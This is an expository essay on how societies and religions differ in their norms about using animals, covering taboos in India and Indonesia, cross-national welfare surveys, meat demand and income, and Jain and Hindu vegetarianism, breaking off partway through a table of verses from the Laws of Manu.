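# Cultural and religious differences in norms about using animals

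## How societies differ in using animals

Nearly every society uses animals. People eat them, use their wool and skins, put them to work, race and fight them for sport, experiment on them, sacrifice them to gods and keep them for company. Societies disagree about which of these uses are acceptable, and for which animals. A norm about animals is a shared rule on that question, written or unwritten. A Hindu family that refuses to cook beef is following such a norm, as is a Spanish crowd that applauds the death of a bull.

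Dogs illustrate the range well because they live almost everywhere people do. Chira, Kirby and colleagues (2023), in *Function predicts how people treat their dogs in a global sample*, reviewed ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of a people's way of life) from 124 societies that had had little contact with one another. They counted five main jobs for dogs: hunting, keeping watch, herding, guarding herds and hauling loads. Dogs hunted in 81 of the societies and kept watch in 55. Of the 108 societies with usable records, half gave dogs only one of the five jobs. Smith (2026), in *Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs*, describes a rarer use among the Coast Salish of the Pacific Northwest, who bred a woolly dog and wove its hair into blankets. Some societies have traditionally eaten dogs, and many others have a strong taboo against it.

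How societies treat animals varies with how they use them. In the sample that Chira and colleagues studied, societies that gave dogs more jobs were more likely to care for them and less likely to mistreat them. Yet 32 of the 77 societies with full records showed both care and ill-treatment. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a society counts as caring if people let dogs indoors and as ill-treating if they give dogs no medical care, and many ordinary villages would meet both criteria. Faunalytics' *Human-Companion Animal Dynamics In Cross-Cultural Perspective*, a summary of a survey of 60 societies, reports that people frequently killed their pets and sometimes ate them.

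*Biology Culture and the Origins of Pet Keeping* (2015) accepts that humans have some inborn leanings, such as a fondness for animals that look like infants, but argues that these cannot explain how much pet-keeping varies between societies and over time. On this account, people learn which animals to love mostly from those around them. Part of the evidence is that dog breeds in the United States rise and fall in popularity the way fashions do.

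### Four ways norms vary

Norms differ on which species people may use, for what purpose, by what method, and who may use them. Norms about cows, pigs and dogs in four countries illustrate all of these differences. Indonesia represents Muslim-majority countries here, though they are not all alike.

| | India | Spain | South Korea | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Sacred to many Hindus; a source of milk and farm labour; most states restrict slaughter | Beef and milk; bulls for the ring | Beef and milk | Beef; a sacrifice at the festival of Eid al-Adha |
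| Pig | Forbidden to Muslims; food for some Hindus, Christians and others | Everyday food, fresh or cured | Everyday food | Forbidden to Muslims; food for many Christians and Balinese Hindus |
| Dog | Pet, guard and street animal; food in parts of the north-east | Pet and hunting dog | Pet; also food, though a 2024 law ends the meat trade in 2027 | Pet or guard for some, unclean to many Muslims; food in some regions |

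Societies differ most visibly in which species they eat, and in India this also marks religious identity. Pew Research Center's *Eight-in-ten Indians limit meat in their diets* draws on 29,999 interviews from 2019 and 2020. Among Hindus, 72% said that a person who eats beef cannot be a Hindu, while only 49% said so of a person who does not believe in God. Among Muslims, 77% said that a person who eats pork cannot be a Muslim. Beef is forbidden because the cow is holy, and pork because the pig is unclean. Neither rule depends on how much the animal suffers. The Hindu rule also varies by region. According to The Bulwark's *India has become more religious in recent years*, a commentary on the same survey, 41% of Hindus in the south think a person who eats beef can be a Hindu, compared with 9% in the north.

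Even where people agree that a species may be killed, the purpose of the killing can matter. A Spaniard may eat beef and still want the bullring closed because they object to killing as a spectacle. In Indonesia, the purpose of a killing can lead people to honour the animal. ABC News' *Muslims in Asia celebrate Eid al-Adha with sacrifice festival and traditional feast* describes a custom in Pasuruan, a city in East Java, where people dress the sacrificial cow as a bride, with a garland, a shroud, a turban and a prayer mat, and parade it through the city the day before it dies. The villagers call this gratitude and respect.

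The most detailed rules concern how animals are killed. Spanish slaughterhouses ordinarily stun cattle, making them unconscious before cutting their throats, but a Spanish matador kills a bull in public with a sword, without stunning it. Islamic law has requirements for the cut and for what follows it. In August 2018, the animal science faculty of Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta taught these requirements to 500 mosque administrators, according to the university's *Hundreds of participants join cattle slaughter training*. The faculty told them not to start cutting up an animal until it was completely dead.

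Norms also differ in who may act. For a religious festival, the men in charge of a mosque may oversee the killing of an animal, which on any other day is a butcher's job. Other norms limit who may eat certain animals. Among the Mishmi of north-eastern India, custom allows women no meat except fish, pork, wild birds and rats. The Islamic ban on pork applies to Muslims, so a Christian in Jakarta who eats pork breaks no rule of their own religion.

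### Custom, religious rule and law

Norms about using animals can rest on custom, religion or law. Custom rests on what neighbours expect, and they enforce it with approval and shame. Religious rules rest on scripture or on people with the authority to interpret it, and they bind believers. The state makes laws and can punish anyone who breaks them. The three often agree, but where they don't, "the norm in Indonesia" or "the norm in India" is ambiguous because it could refer to any of them.

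People in Kudus, a Muslim town in Central Java, traditionally do not slaughter cows. *Sacred Values Of Cows In Kudus Society’s View* (Adzkiya’ and Rohman, 2019) traces this custom to Sunan Kudus, one of the nine saints who by tradition brought Islam to Java. He told his followers to spare cows out of respect for Hindus. Most people in the town still honour cows, though their understanding of the reason has shifted, and the town has no traditional beef dish. The custom is stricter than Islam, which permits Muslims to eat beef and to sacrifice cattle. *Motif Larangan Penyembelihan Sapi oleh Sunan Kudus*, an Indonesian article on the motive for the ban, notes that some Muslims who hold closely to the texts now question it because Islam permits both. The ban began as a religious ruling, which shows how a religious norm can become a local custom over a few centuries.

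Religious rules can also become law. Indonesia requires certification that products are halal, meaning lawful under Islam. A product or restaurant without a certificate must declare that it does not comply with Islamic law, and the authorities could withdraw products that ignore the requirement (Juwita, *Businesses ‘not ready’ as halal deadline nears, push delays*, 2026). Sellers can still offer pork if they declare that it is not halal. The government has postponed the deadline for some products and services by two years (Antara News, *RI extends halal certification mandate for select sectors to Oct. 2028*, 2026).

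Most Muslim authorities in Indonesia forbid dog meat, but some non-Muslim communities eat it by custom. The country is one of a handful that still permit its sale, Asia News Network (2025) reported, though local governments have begun to ban the trade. Jakarta's ban dates to November 24, 2025, according to RRI's *Jakarta Bans Dog and Cat Meat Trade to Protect Public Health* (2025). The regulation covers dogs, cats, monkeys, bats, civets and similar animals because they can all carry rabies. Antara News described it as a ban on eating the meat too, but the two articles of the regulation it cites deal with trade and slaughter. Yogyakarta's provincial council approved a similar ban in August 2026, according to Hidayat's *DIY Larang Perdagangan Anjing hingga Kelelawar untuk Pangan* (2026).

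Jakarta's stated reason for banning dog meat is disease, not Islamic law or cruelty, although animal rights activists welcomed the ban. In a country of many religions, a public health reason has the advantage that a Christian who eats dog can accept it without accepting a Muslim food rule. The text of a law can therefore be a poor guide to what its supporters believe about animals.

### What the main terms mean

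Animal welfare is how well an animal's life goes for the animal, including its pain, fear, health and freedom to behave naturally. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), the intergovernmental body that sets animal welfare standards, works from "five freedoms" first drawn up in 1965. WOAH's *Animal Welfare* lists them as freedom from hunger and thirst, from fear and distress, from physical discomfort, and from pain, injury and disease, plus the freedom to behave normally. According to the same page, perceptions of welfare differ between cultures.

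Welfare in this sense is compatible with killing. WOAH's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* states that using animals is a major benefit to people and brings a duty to protect the animals' welfare as far as practicable. It also states that weighing the different parts of welfare often involves value judgements. Measurements of stress and injury help in judging whether a hen is better off safe in a cage or at some risk outdoors, but they don't settle how much each should count.

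Animal rights is the more demanding idea that animals have claims, for instance to their lives and their liberty, that human benefit does not override. The American philosopher Tom Regan argued that many animals have such claims because they are, in his phrase, "experiencing subjects of a life", with wants, memories and expectations of their own. At Pasuruan, a welfare advocate would ask how far the bride cow had travelled and how quickly it died, while a rights advocate would object to killing it at all, even quickly.

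Both positions usually start from sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, made it the test in the 1780s, when he wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, and it can therefore be wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* illustrates the view that animals lack this status with Immanuel Kant's remarks on a man who shoots his dog once it is too old to work. Kant held that the man breaches no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity, and that a man who is cruel to animals grows hard towards people. Somebody can therefore firmly condemn cruelty to animals and still deny them moral status. The Indian religious principle of ahimsa, not harming living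 beings, protects animals without reference to rights.

Speciesism is giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Richard Ryder coined the word in Oxford in the 1970s, by analogy with racism, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it. Both used it to criticize people for favoring humans over other animals. The term also applies to someone who would campaign to save a dog but gives no thought to a pig, unless that person can point to a relevant difference other than species. Most societies favor some animal species over others, but they differ in which ones they favor.

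### Difference, relativism and error

Disagreement between societies about animals does not imply that each society is right by its own standards. Another possibility is that some are simply mistaken.

Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that norms differ between societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes a strong form of it, in which the disagreements between societies are deep and much more important than the agreements. Critics reply that many disputes that look moral are really about something else. A Hindu and a Muslim may agree that one must respect what is holy but disagree about whether a cow is holy. The Muslims of Kudus spare cows out of respect for their neighbours, a value that people in beef-eating towns share. Wong's *Descriptive relativism* (1998) reports the relativist's answer that such explanations work for some disagreements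 but not for others, and gives eating animals as an example where they fail. Bullfighting seems to be another, because many of its Spanish supporters and opponents would still disagree if they settled every factual question about it.

Metaethical relativism is the claim that a moral judgement is true or justified only relative to a group's standards. Eating dog would then be right in one society and wrong in another, with no further fact about who is correct. Philosophers generally agree that moral disagreement, however deep, is not enough to establish relativism. People have disagreed about the shape of the earth without all being right. The relativist needs the further premise that reasoning could not resolve the moral disagreement even in principle. Relativism also faces the practical difficulty of deciding which group sets the standard. Among southern Hindus, 41% say that a person who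 eats beef can be a Hindu and 50% say not, so there is no single norm that is clearly "right for" southern Hindus.

Saying that some societies are mistaken assumes objectivism, the view that moral judgements are true or false for everyone. Someone can hold this view without knowing which society is mistaken, and may well suspect their own. Ordinary people seem to move between objectivism and relativism. In experiments reviewed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people were more likely to insist that only one side of a moral dispute can be right when both sides belonged to the same culture. A Madrid resident who thinks bullfighting there is wrong but doesn't mind people eating dog soup in Seoul would fit that pattern.

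In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) uses the term normative relativism for the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who live by another morality. Most philosophers think relativism doesn't lead to this doctrine, though many people assume it does. If a relativist's own society demands action against cruelty abroad, relativism gives them no reason to hold back. An objectivist may be sure that a foreign practice is wrong and still think that outsiders would do more harm by interfering.

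These differences matter in practice for AI models, because users in Delhi, Madrid, Seoul and Jakarta may ask the same model for a beef recipe or whether a festival is cruel. Giving them all the same answer applies one society's norm to everyone else, but a model that adapts its answer to the place has to choose between law, religion and local custom. These conflict, for example, when a user in Kudus asks about slaughtering a cow.

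## What people say about animals and how much meat they eat

Researchers can study what a society thinks about animals by asking its people or by looking at what they eat. In surveys, large majorities in nearly every country say that animals' welfare matters to them. Yet people are eating more meat, and consumption is growing fastest in countries where incomes are rising from a low level.

### What people agree on

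*International perceptions of animals and the importance of their welfare* (Sinclair et al., 2022) reports a survey of 4,291 people in 14 countries, carried out between April and October 2021. Interviewers approached people in public places in 11 of the countries, while participants in Brazil, Britain and the United States answered online. Everyone saw or heard a definition of animal welfare and then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers counted answers of 5 or more as agreement. Overall, 87% agreed that the welfare of farmed animals in their country was important to them, and 88% said the same of companion animals. The table shows the share of people who agreed with three of the statements in eight of the countries.

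| | Farmed animals' welfare is important to me | I would pay more for products kinder to animals | Laws protecting animals' welfare are important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Pakistan | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Australia | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| Brazil | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Britain | 89% | 86% | 92% |
| Sudan | 85% | 76% | 83% |
| Bangladesh | 83% | 53% | 78% |
| Nigeria | 78% | 70% | 83% |

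Nigeria's 78% is the lowest figure for farmed animals in the study, and Pakistan's figure is higher than Britain's. People in poor countries are evidently willing to say they care about animals.

People in different countries who say animal welfare is important may not mean the same thing by it. In Bangladesh, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, farmed animals mattered to more people than companion animals did, the reverse of the usual pattern. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that many families in these countries live alongside their animals and depend on them. A Londoner who has no contact with goats and a Bangladeshi household that keeps them can both sincerely call goats' welfare important, but the household also has its livelihood in mind, because it loses income when its goats fall ill.

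People also broadly agree that animals have minds. For *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,025 children aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults in 33 communities, from towns in Germany to forager communities in Namibia and the Republic of the Congo. Interviewers asked whether animals have thoughts and feelings and, if so, whether these are like a human's. People answered in their own words, and coders later sorted the answers.

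From these answers, the researchers estimated that a child of average age, nearly 11, had a 97% chance of saying that animals have feelings and an 88% chance of saying that they have thoughts. The child had a 78% chance of calling animals' thoughts different from human ones, but would most likely call their feelings the same. "Different" was the most likely answer about thoughts in 31 of the 33 communities. However, a 16-year-old in rural Syria said of an animal, "He thinks like humans, he knows what people want from him". Most adults also thought that animals' thoughts differ from ours, but the sample averages fewer than six adults per community, too few to conclude much about any one place.

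People seem to base a being's moral status on what they believe about its mind. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (2026) reports on 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In all six countries, the moral standing that people gave a being depended most on how much they thought it could feel pleasure and pain. This is hard to reconcile with the bans on pork and beef in some of the same societies, which are based on purity and holiness instead.

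### Where countries differ

Countries differ more when researchers ask about particular practices. *Students' attitudes to animal welfare and rights in Europe and Asia* (Phillips, Izmirli and colleagues, 2012) asked 3,433 students in 11 countries how acceptable they found 43 ways of treating animals. It combined the answers into several indices, on which a higher score means stronger objection. On the animal welfare index, European students generally scored higher than Asian ones, and Chinese students scored lowest. On the index for killing animals, China scored third highest, at 58, while Norway, Sweden and Britain scored between 36 and 38.

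Norwegian students objected more than Chinese students to poor treatment of animals but much less to killing them. This is roughly the difference between animal welfare and animal rights, so no single ranking can show which country "cares more about animals". The killing index is imprecise, however, because the researchers built it from whichever answers tended to correlate, including answers about watching animals in experiments and destroying the habitat of endangered species.

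The largest survey covered about 21,000 people in 23 countries. Mercy For Animals, an animal rights organisation, paid for the data collection in 2021, and more than one team has analysed the results. *Views On Animals Shaped By Cultural And Personal Factors*, a summary by the research charity Faunalytics, describes an analysis of speciesism in which researchers classed eight of the countries as Eastern and 14 as Western, and left Russia out of both groups. According to the summary, people in the Eastern countries agreed more with statements such as "Humans should be allowed to use farm animals as we want" and were less likely to believe that animals feel pain and emotions.

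Averages for "the East" can mislead. In Thailand, where nearly everyone in the sample was Buddhist, 86% told Sinclair and colleagues that fish have emotions, compared with 62% across all 14 countries. British respondents were the least likely to agree. In the 23-country study, the East–West contrast was also weaker in people's reasons for eating meat. Countries within both groups varied widely in how far people called eating meat natural, normal, necessary or nice.

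Religion affects how people see particular species. Hinduism and Islam both keep followers from eating a particular animal, the cow and the pig respectively, but only Hinduism seems to make people fonder of the animal. *Exploring Public Support for Farmed Animal Welfare Policy and Advocacy* (Bryant, Hopwood and colleagues, 2024) used the 23-country data to compare how personally connected people felt to different farm animals, on a scale from 1 to 7. In India, Hindus felt closer to cows than non-Hindus did, by about 0.6 points. In Indonesia and Malaysia, Muslims felt less connected to pigs than non-Muslims did, by about 1.8 points.

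Even so, religion alone is a poor predictor of attitudes toward animals. Sinclair and colleagues found that, on average, people in Pakistan did not consider the welfare of dogs important, while people in Malaysia, another Muslim-majority country, did. Yet 92% of Pakistani respondents said that companion animals' welfare mattered to them, though they may have been thinking of cats and parrots.

Results for India seem to conflict. In the study by Sinclair and colleagues, 85% of Indians said farmed animals' welfare was important to them, and in the 23-country survey, Indians found it harder than others to justify eating animals. But Mata, Dos-Santos and Cocksedge (2023), in *Attitudinal and Behavioural Differences towards Farm Animal Welfare among Consumers*, analysed a 2018 survey of 5,172 people in Brazil, Russia, India, China and the United States, and found Indians the least supportive of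 farm animal welfare. The wording may partly explain this. People rated the statement that it is important to them that "animals used for food are well cared for", and someone who thinks nobody should eat animals might hesitate to agree. The Indian sample was also entirely urban.

### Expected patterns that did not appear

There is only weak evidence that concern for animals grows with wealth. Students in Serbia and Macedonia, two of the poorer countries in the study by Phillips and colleagues, were among the most concerned about welfare, and a country's average student spending was only weakly related to its scores. However, Sinclair and colleagues found that the more developed a country was, the smaller the gap between the importance its people gave to human welfare and to dog welfare. They left Pakistan out of this comparison because it fitted the pattern so badly. People in Australia,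 Brazil and Chile rated dog welfare as more important than human welfare.

Bryant and colleagues registered ten predictions before analysing their data, and only four clearly held. They expected people to feel less connected to animals that their country eats. People in India did feel more connected to cows, but India was the only country in the sample that does not eat them, so this result compares one country with all the rest. The researchers found no such difference for pigs and goats. They suggest that people who keep goats may become attached to them and eat them anyway.

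That may be true, but the test was poor. The published lists of goat-eating and non-goat-eating countries both include Mexico, Russia, Singapore and Spain. The researchers also classed Singapore as a country that doesn't eat pigs, although most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese and pork is commonly eaten there. Groupings like these could easily have hidden a real difference.

Two predictions about activism also failed. Countries with more animal advocacy organisations per person did not show more support for such organisations, and people in countries with more civic activism were no more willing to campaign for animals. As predicted, people support farm animal welfare more strongly in countries with stronger laws on it. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether opinion produced the laws or the laws changed opinion. The link may be weak, since Swedish students scored low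 on both welfare and rights despite their country's strict laws. Phillips and colleagues think Swedes may accept a practice because they trust the state to control it.

Neldner and colleagues found that, contrary to their prediction, older children were more willing than younger ones to attribute thoughts to animals in almost every community they studied. The main exception was a rural Hai//om community in Namibia, where willingness fell slightly with age, even though Hai//om adults attributed thoughts and feelings to animals as readily as adults elsewhere.

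### How far to trust the surveys

Results can depend heavily on the survey, as they did in China. In the 2018 data, 46% of Chinese people said it was important that farmed animals were well cared for. Three years later, 81.5% told Sinclair and colleagues that farmed animals' welfare was important to them. A change in opinion over three years is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The second sample was young, 85% had been to university, and the survey used different questions and a different method.

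Other samples have similar problems. Sinclair and colleagues recruited Brazilians through an Instagram advertisement about the relationship between people and animals, which probably attracted animal lovers. Almost a quarter of their Australian participants ate no meat, about twice the national share. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 1,018 students from China but only 45 from Ireland. The 23-country survey used online panels, and its participants reported an average of more than 15 years of education in India, 16.4 in Thailand and 9.6 in the Netherlands. Either the panels reached very different parts of Thai and Dutch society, or people understood a simple question about schooling in different ways and may well have misread the questions about animals too.

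Translation is harder for abstract terms. In the study by Sinclair and colleagues, about 30% of Chinese participants said they did not know what "animal welfare" meant, and early Chinese translations of the term may have caused confusion. All the American participants claimed at least some understanding, but in the United States "welfare" also suggests government payments to the poor.

Psychologists developed and tested most of their attitude scales in Western countries, so the same score may mean different things elsewhere. Northrope and Ruby (2024), in *Speciesism and Perceptions of Animal Farming Practices as Predictors of Meat Consumption*, gave a standard speciesism scale to 341 people in Australia and 193 in Hong Kong. Statistical checks showed that the scale measured the same attitude in both places, but that people with the same level of speciesism could score differently depending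 on where they lived. The scale can therefore be used to compare people within each place, but comparing average scores between East and West could be misleading. The 23-country researchers did check that their statements had mostly the same meaning across cultures, which reduces the problem without removing it.

Finally, some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. Bryant and colleagues measured support for farm animal welfare with four statements, all worded in its favour, so a person who agrees out of politeness is counted as a supporter. The same tendency may explain a puzzling result in the 23-country survey. People who believed more strongly that animals feel pain and emotions were also more likely to call eating them normal, natural and nice, particularly in the East. Faunalytics interprets this as people rationalising a choice that troubles them, but people who agree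 with everything would produce the same pattern. This tendency cannot explain all the results, because belief in animal feelings also went with *less* agreement that humans may use animals as they like. A survey that included opposite versions of each statement could help separate the two explanations.

### Income and meat

Diets change as countries grow richer. People typically eat less of their diet as grains and other starchy staples and more as meat, dairy, fats and sugar, a shift that the nutrition researcher Barry Popkin called the nutrition transition. Economists measure how strongly meat buying responds to income with the income elasticity of demand:

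income elasticity = percentage change in quantity bought ÷ percentage change in income

In an invented example, a family's income rises by 10%, from $4,000 to $4,400 a year, and the meat it buys rises by 6%, from 50 kg to 53 kg. The elasticity is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. The effect compounds for larger changes, so if income doubled and the elasticity stayed at 0.6, the amount of meat would be multiplied by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, rising from 50 kg to 76 kg. With an elasticity of 0.1, it would rise by only 7%. Because the elasticity usually falls as people get richer, meat eating grows fastest in countries that are rising out of poverty.

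International forecasts show this pattern. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes a yearly outlook with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). According to *Emerging economies to drive animal food production growth*, the OECD's press release on the 2025 edition, the average person's calories from livestock and fish will rise by 6% worldwide over the decade, and by 24% in lower-middle-income countries.

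For meat alone, the 2026 edition predicts slower growth. OECD's *Meat*, a chapter of that edition, puts consumption at nearly 30 kg per person a year by 2035, measured as the weight sold in shops. That is only about 0.7 kg, or 2.4%, more than in 2023–25. Total consumption will rise by 12% to around 412 million tonnes, according to 3tres3's *Global meat consumption growth to slow over next decade* (2026), a trade website's extract from the outlook. Roughly four-fifths of the total increase will therefore come from population growth.

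The number of animals killed depends on the type of meat people eat. The 2025 edition, as quoted in 3tres3's *What to expect in the global meat market in the next decade* (2025), projected that poultry consumption would grow by 21% by 2034, compared with 13% for beef and 5% for pig meat, which would grow in most regions but not in China. A chicken provides far less meat than a cow, so each extra tonne of poultry means killing many more animals than a tonne of beef. The students surveyed by Phillips and colleagues also ranked chickens low in their capacity to feel, below rats.

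Poverty and taboo can both keep meat consumption low. Northrope and Ruby note that in China, meat was traditionally for special occasions and people with higher incomes, while Japan and India had taboos against it. Where people eat little meat because they can't afford it, higher incomes will soon change that, but a taboo can persist as people get richer. Even so, meat eating has increased in parts of Asia as they have become more Westernised.

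Religious restraint is the main reason India eats less meat than its income would predict. In the Pew survey, eight in ten Indians said they limit meat in some way. People who never eat meat lower a country's average consumption without changing how quickly it responds to income. If a third of the population eats no meat and the rest eat 30 kg each, the average is 20 kg. If the meat-eaters then buy 6% more, the average also rises by 6%, to 21.2 kg. People who eat some meat but refuse beef, or abstain on certain days, can both lower the average and slow its response to income, because extra money won't make them buy what they refuse.

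In rich countries, meat consumption levels off partly because people already eat as much meat as they want. They may spend a pay rise on better cuts or on something else. The 2025 outlook also attributes stagnation in some high-income countries partly to growing concern about animal welfare, the environment and health. Welfare is probably a small part of this. In an American study that Sinclair and colleagues cite, it accounted for 4–5% of the importance shoppers gave to a product's different qualities, while food safety and freshness each accounted for more than 20%.

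### The gap between concern and consumption

Someone who cares about animal welfare could consistently eat animals that had lived well, but many people who say they care do not believe that most farm animals live well. Bryant and colleagues compared people's guesses about the share of farm animals on large industrial farms with estimates of the share of laying hens in cages, an imperfect proxy for factory farming as a whole. People guessed too low in 18 of 21 countries, but the average guess in every country was still between 50% and 70%. Ignorance of farming therefore explains only part of the gap between people's stated concern for animals and how much meat they eat.

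Researchers call the conflict between caring about animals and eating them the meat paradox. In *Meating of the Minds*, Tan, Bastian and Smillie studied how meat-eaters respond when reminded that meat involves suffering. In two studies, of 355 and 251 people, those most committed to meat played down animals' minds more than others did. If this happens widely, what people eat partly shapes what they say about animal minds. A survey that finds less belief in animal feelings in one country may then reflect that country's diet.

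Price also matters. Bangladesh has the largest gap in the table above, with 83% saying that farmed animals' welfare is important but only 53% saying that they would pay more for it. The Bangladeshi respondents had little money to spare, and their answers are probably more candid than those of the 97% in Chile. Mata and colleagues examined a question about whether low meat prices matter more than the well-being of animals used for food. Indians and Chinese were the least willing to accept higher prices for the animals' sake. Even here, respondents did not actually have to pay more. In a study of British, Italian and Swedish shoppers that Northrope and Ruby cite, most people called animal welfare very important, but fewer than half always considered it when buying meat.

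Personal attitudes may also guide diets less in some societies than in others. In Northrope and Ruby's Australian sample, speciesism and beliefs about farming together explained 23% of the variation in how often people ate red meat, compared with 2% in their Hong Kong sample. Earlier research found that what friends and family eat had a particularly strong influence on people in Hong Kong and India. The Hong Kong sample was small and much younger than the Australian one, so age may account for some of the difference.

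These results limit what consumption and survey data can show about a society's norms. A country with low meat consumption may have a norm against meat, or it may just be poor, and the two become easier to tell apart as incomes rise. An average of 20 kg per person could describe a country where everyone eats a little, or one where half the people eat 40 kg and the other half eat none because they would be ashamed to. Survey questions about animal welfare in general are also of limited use, since almost everyone endorses it. To learn whether a country accepts caged hens, a researcher would do better to ask people about cages and the price of cage-free eggs, and then check which eggs they buy.

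## Jain and Hindu vegetarianism

Jains and many Hindus avoid meat on the principle of ahimsa, or not harming living beings. Jains derive their diet fairly directly from their doctrine of the soul. Hindu vegetarianism has a more complicated history, because the oldest Hindu scriptures prescribe animal sacrifice and diet has long been a sign of caste, the hereditary ranking of Hindu society that places Brahmins, the priestly class, at the top.

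### How ahimsa becomes a Jain diet

Jainism has between four and five million followers, nearly all in India. The *Acaranga Sutra*, one of its oldest scriptures, states as an eternal law that "all breathing, existing, living, sentient creatures should not be slain" (translated by Jacobi in *Jaina Sutras, Part II*). The law also forbids abusing, tormenting or driving away any creature.

The *Âkârânga Sutra* (another spelling of the title) gives an argument for this law, aimed at some Brahmins and ascetics who, according to the scripture, taught that people may kill living beings. In this argument, a Jain asks them whether they find pain pleasant or unpleasant. Once they admit that it is unpleasant, the Jain can reply that every other living being finds it unpleasant too.

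Jains believe that harming others also damages the person who does it, because karma is a fine matter that clings to the soul and keeps it in the cycle of rebirth. *Tattvartha Sutra*, by Umaswati and Doshi, is the one summary of doctrine that all Jain sects accept. Actions of body, speech and mind draw karma in, and passions such as anger and greed make it stick. Vows and austerities stop the inflow and shed the karma already there, until the soul is free. The text defines injury as taking life through passion or carelessness, so a monk who treads on a beetle because he wasn't looking has done wrong even if he meant no harm.

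This doctrine complicates eating, because Jains believe that plants, earth, water, fire and air also have souls, so nobody can eat without harming something. Jains therefore rank living beings by their number of senses and treat harm to a being with more senses as worse. The examples in the table come from Doshi's commentary.

| Senses | Examples |
|---|---|
| Touch | Earth, water, fire, air, plants |
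| Touch and taste | Earthworms, leeches |
| Touch, taste and smell | Ants, bugs |
| Touch, taste, smell and sight | Flies, bees, mosquitoes |
| All five | Birds, beasts, humans, gods and beings in hell |

Zoologists would classify some of these animals differently, since most ants can see. In the Jain classification, a chicken has as many senses as a human and a cabbage has only one, which is the difference that matters for diet.

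Monks and nuns vow to avoid harming beings at every level of the ranking. In Jacobi's translation, the first of their five great vows renounces killing any living being, "whether movable or immovable", causing others to kill, and consenting to killing. They therefore beg for food instead of farming or cooking, and they must inspect their food and drink for living things. Laypeople take a lighter form of the vow. Vijay K. Jain's edition of the *Tattvartha Sutra* calls partial abstention a small vow and complete abstention a great one. The householder's small vow protects beings with two or more senses, which include ants but not plants, so a lay Jain may boil a cabbage.

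Meat, fish and eggs are therefore forbidden to both groups. Many Jains also refuse onions, potatoes and other root vegetables, because pulling up the root kills the whole plant and because Jain teachers hold that roots contain countless tiny souls. Pew Research Center's *Religion in India* (2021) found that 92% of Jains called themselves vegetarian and 67% avoided root vegetables. An emigrant from India interviewed for *Jainism’s Intersection with Contemporary Ethical Movements* (2012) also gave up honey, alcohol and vegetables with many seeds, and ate before sunset. Cooking in daylight makes it easier to see insects that fly into the food.

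Ahimsa also leads Jain charities to run shelters called panjrapoles, many of them in Gujarat, for old, sick and abandoned livestock. These shelters generally keep an animal until it dies naturally, even when a Western vet would euthanize it to end its pain. Jains regard euthanasia as killing, though someone concerned only with welfare might prefer it.

Whether Jains should consume milk is harder to settle. They have done so for millennia, and *Ahimsa Crisis You Decide*, by Sulekh C. Jain, describes its use in temple worship, cooking and medicine. The magazine Jain Avenue acknowledges that Jain scriptures do not explicitly tell people to give up milk, but argues that taking surplus milk from a family's own cow was very different from buying it from a modern dairy farm, which treats animals as a resource. Dairy farming also produces male calves and worn-out cows that farmers have little reason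 to feed. Sparing a carrot, which has one sense, while buying milk from a farm that sends five-sensed animals to slaughter seems to reverse the Jain ranking of living beings by their number of senses.

*Vegetarianism and Veganism in Jainism*, an essay by a Jain cook, calls veganism a logical extension of ahimsa but says it is still uncommon among Jains. When the Jain Center of Southern California moved to a vegan menu, its members argued about whether Jains should consume dairy at all. The argument that milking a cow does not kill it is a good defence of milk from herds whose owners keep every animal for life, but few people in cities can buy such milk.

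### From Vedic sacrifice to ahimsa

Early Hindu religion centred on sacrifice. In *The Untouchables* (1948), B. R. Ambedkar collected evidence that its priests killed and ate cattle. Ambedkar, a jurist from a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable, led the drafting of India's constitution. In the Rig Veda, the oldest Hindu scripture, the god Indra speaks of people cooking oxen for him. A later ritual text prescribes sacrificing a dwarf ox to Vishnu, a black cow to Pushan and a red cow to Rudra. Hosts killed cows for important guests so often that one word for a guest, *go-ghna*, meant "cow-killer".

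Other passages suggest the opposite. The Rig Veda calls the cow *aghnya*, "not to be killed", and one ritual text tells the sacrificer not to eat cow or ox. Ambedkar thinks *aghnya* referred only to cows that were giving milk. He reads the ritual text as a warning against excess, which suggests eating beef was common.

Jains and Buddhists attacked animal sacrifice from about the fifth century BCE. Two centuries later the emperor Ashoka, a convert to Buddhism, banned sacrifice in his capital. According to one of his inscriptions, hundreds of thousands of animals were once killed each day for curry in his kitchen, but the number had fallen to two peacocks and an antelope, and the antelope was not always killed. Brahmins gradually adopted ahimsa (nonviolence) too. By 412 CE, an inscription at Sanchi in central India equated killing a cow with killing a Brahmin.

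*The Laws of Manu*, the most respected Hindu lawbook, dates from the middle of this change, probably around the second century CE. Its fifth chapter both permits and condemns eating meat.

| Verses that permit meat | Verses that condemn meat |
|---|---|
| 5.30: Eating the creatures destined to be one's food is no sin, even every day | 5.48: Nobody can get meat without injuring living creatures, so a man should shun it |
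| 5.35: A man who refuses meat at a rite where he has a duty to eat it becomes an animal for 21 lives | 5.49: A man should think of the cruelty of tying up and killing animals, and give up meat entirely |
| 5.39: Killing for sacrifice is not killing in the ordinary sense | 5.51: Anyone who permits the killing, or who cuts up, buys, sells, cooks, serves or eats the meat, is a slayer |
| 5.56: Eating meat is no sin, but abstaining brings great rewards | 5.53: Giving up meat earns as much merit as a horse sacrifice every year for a century |

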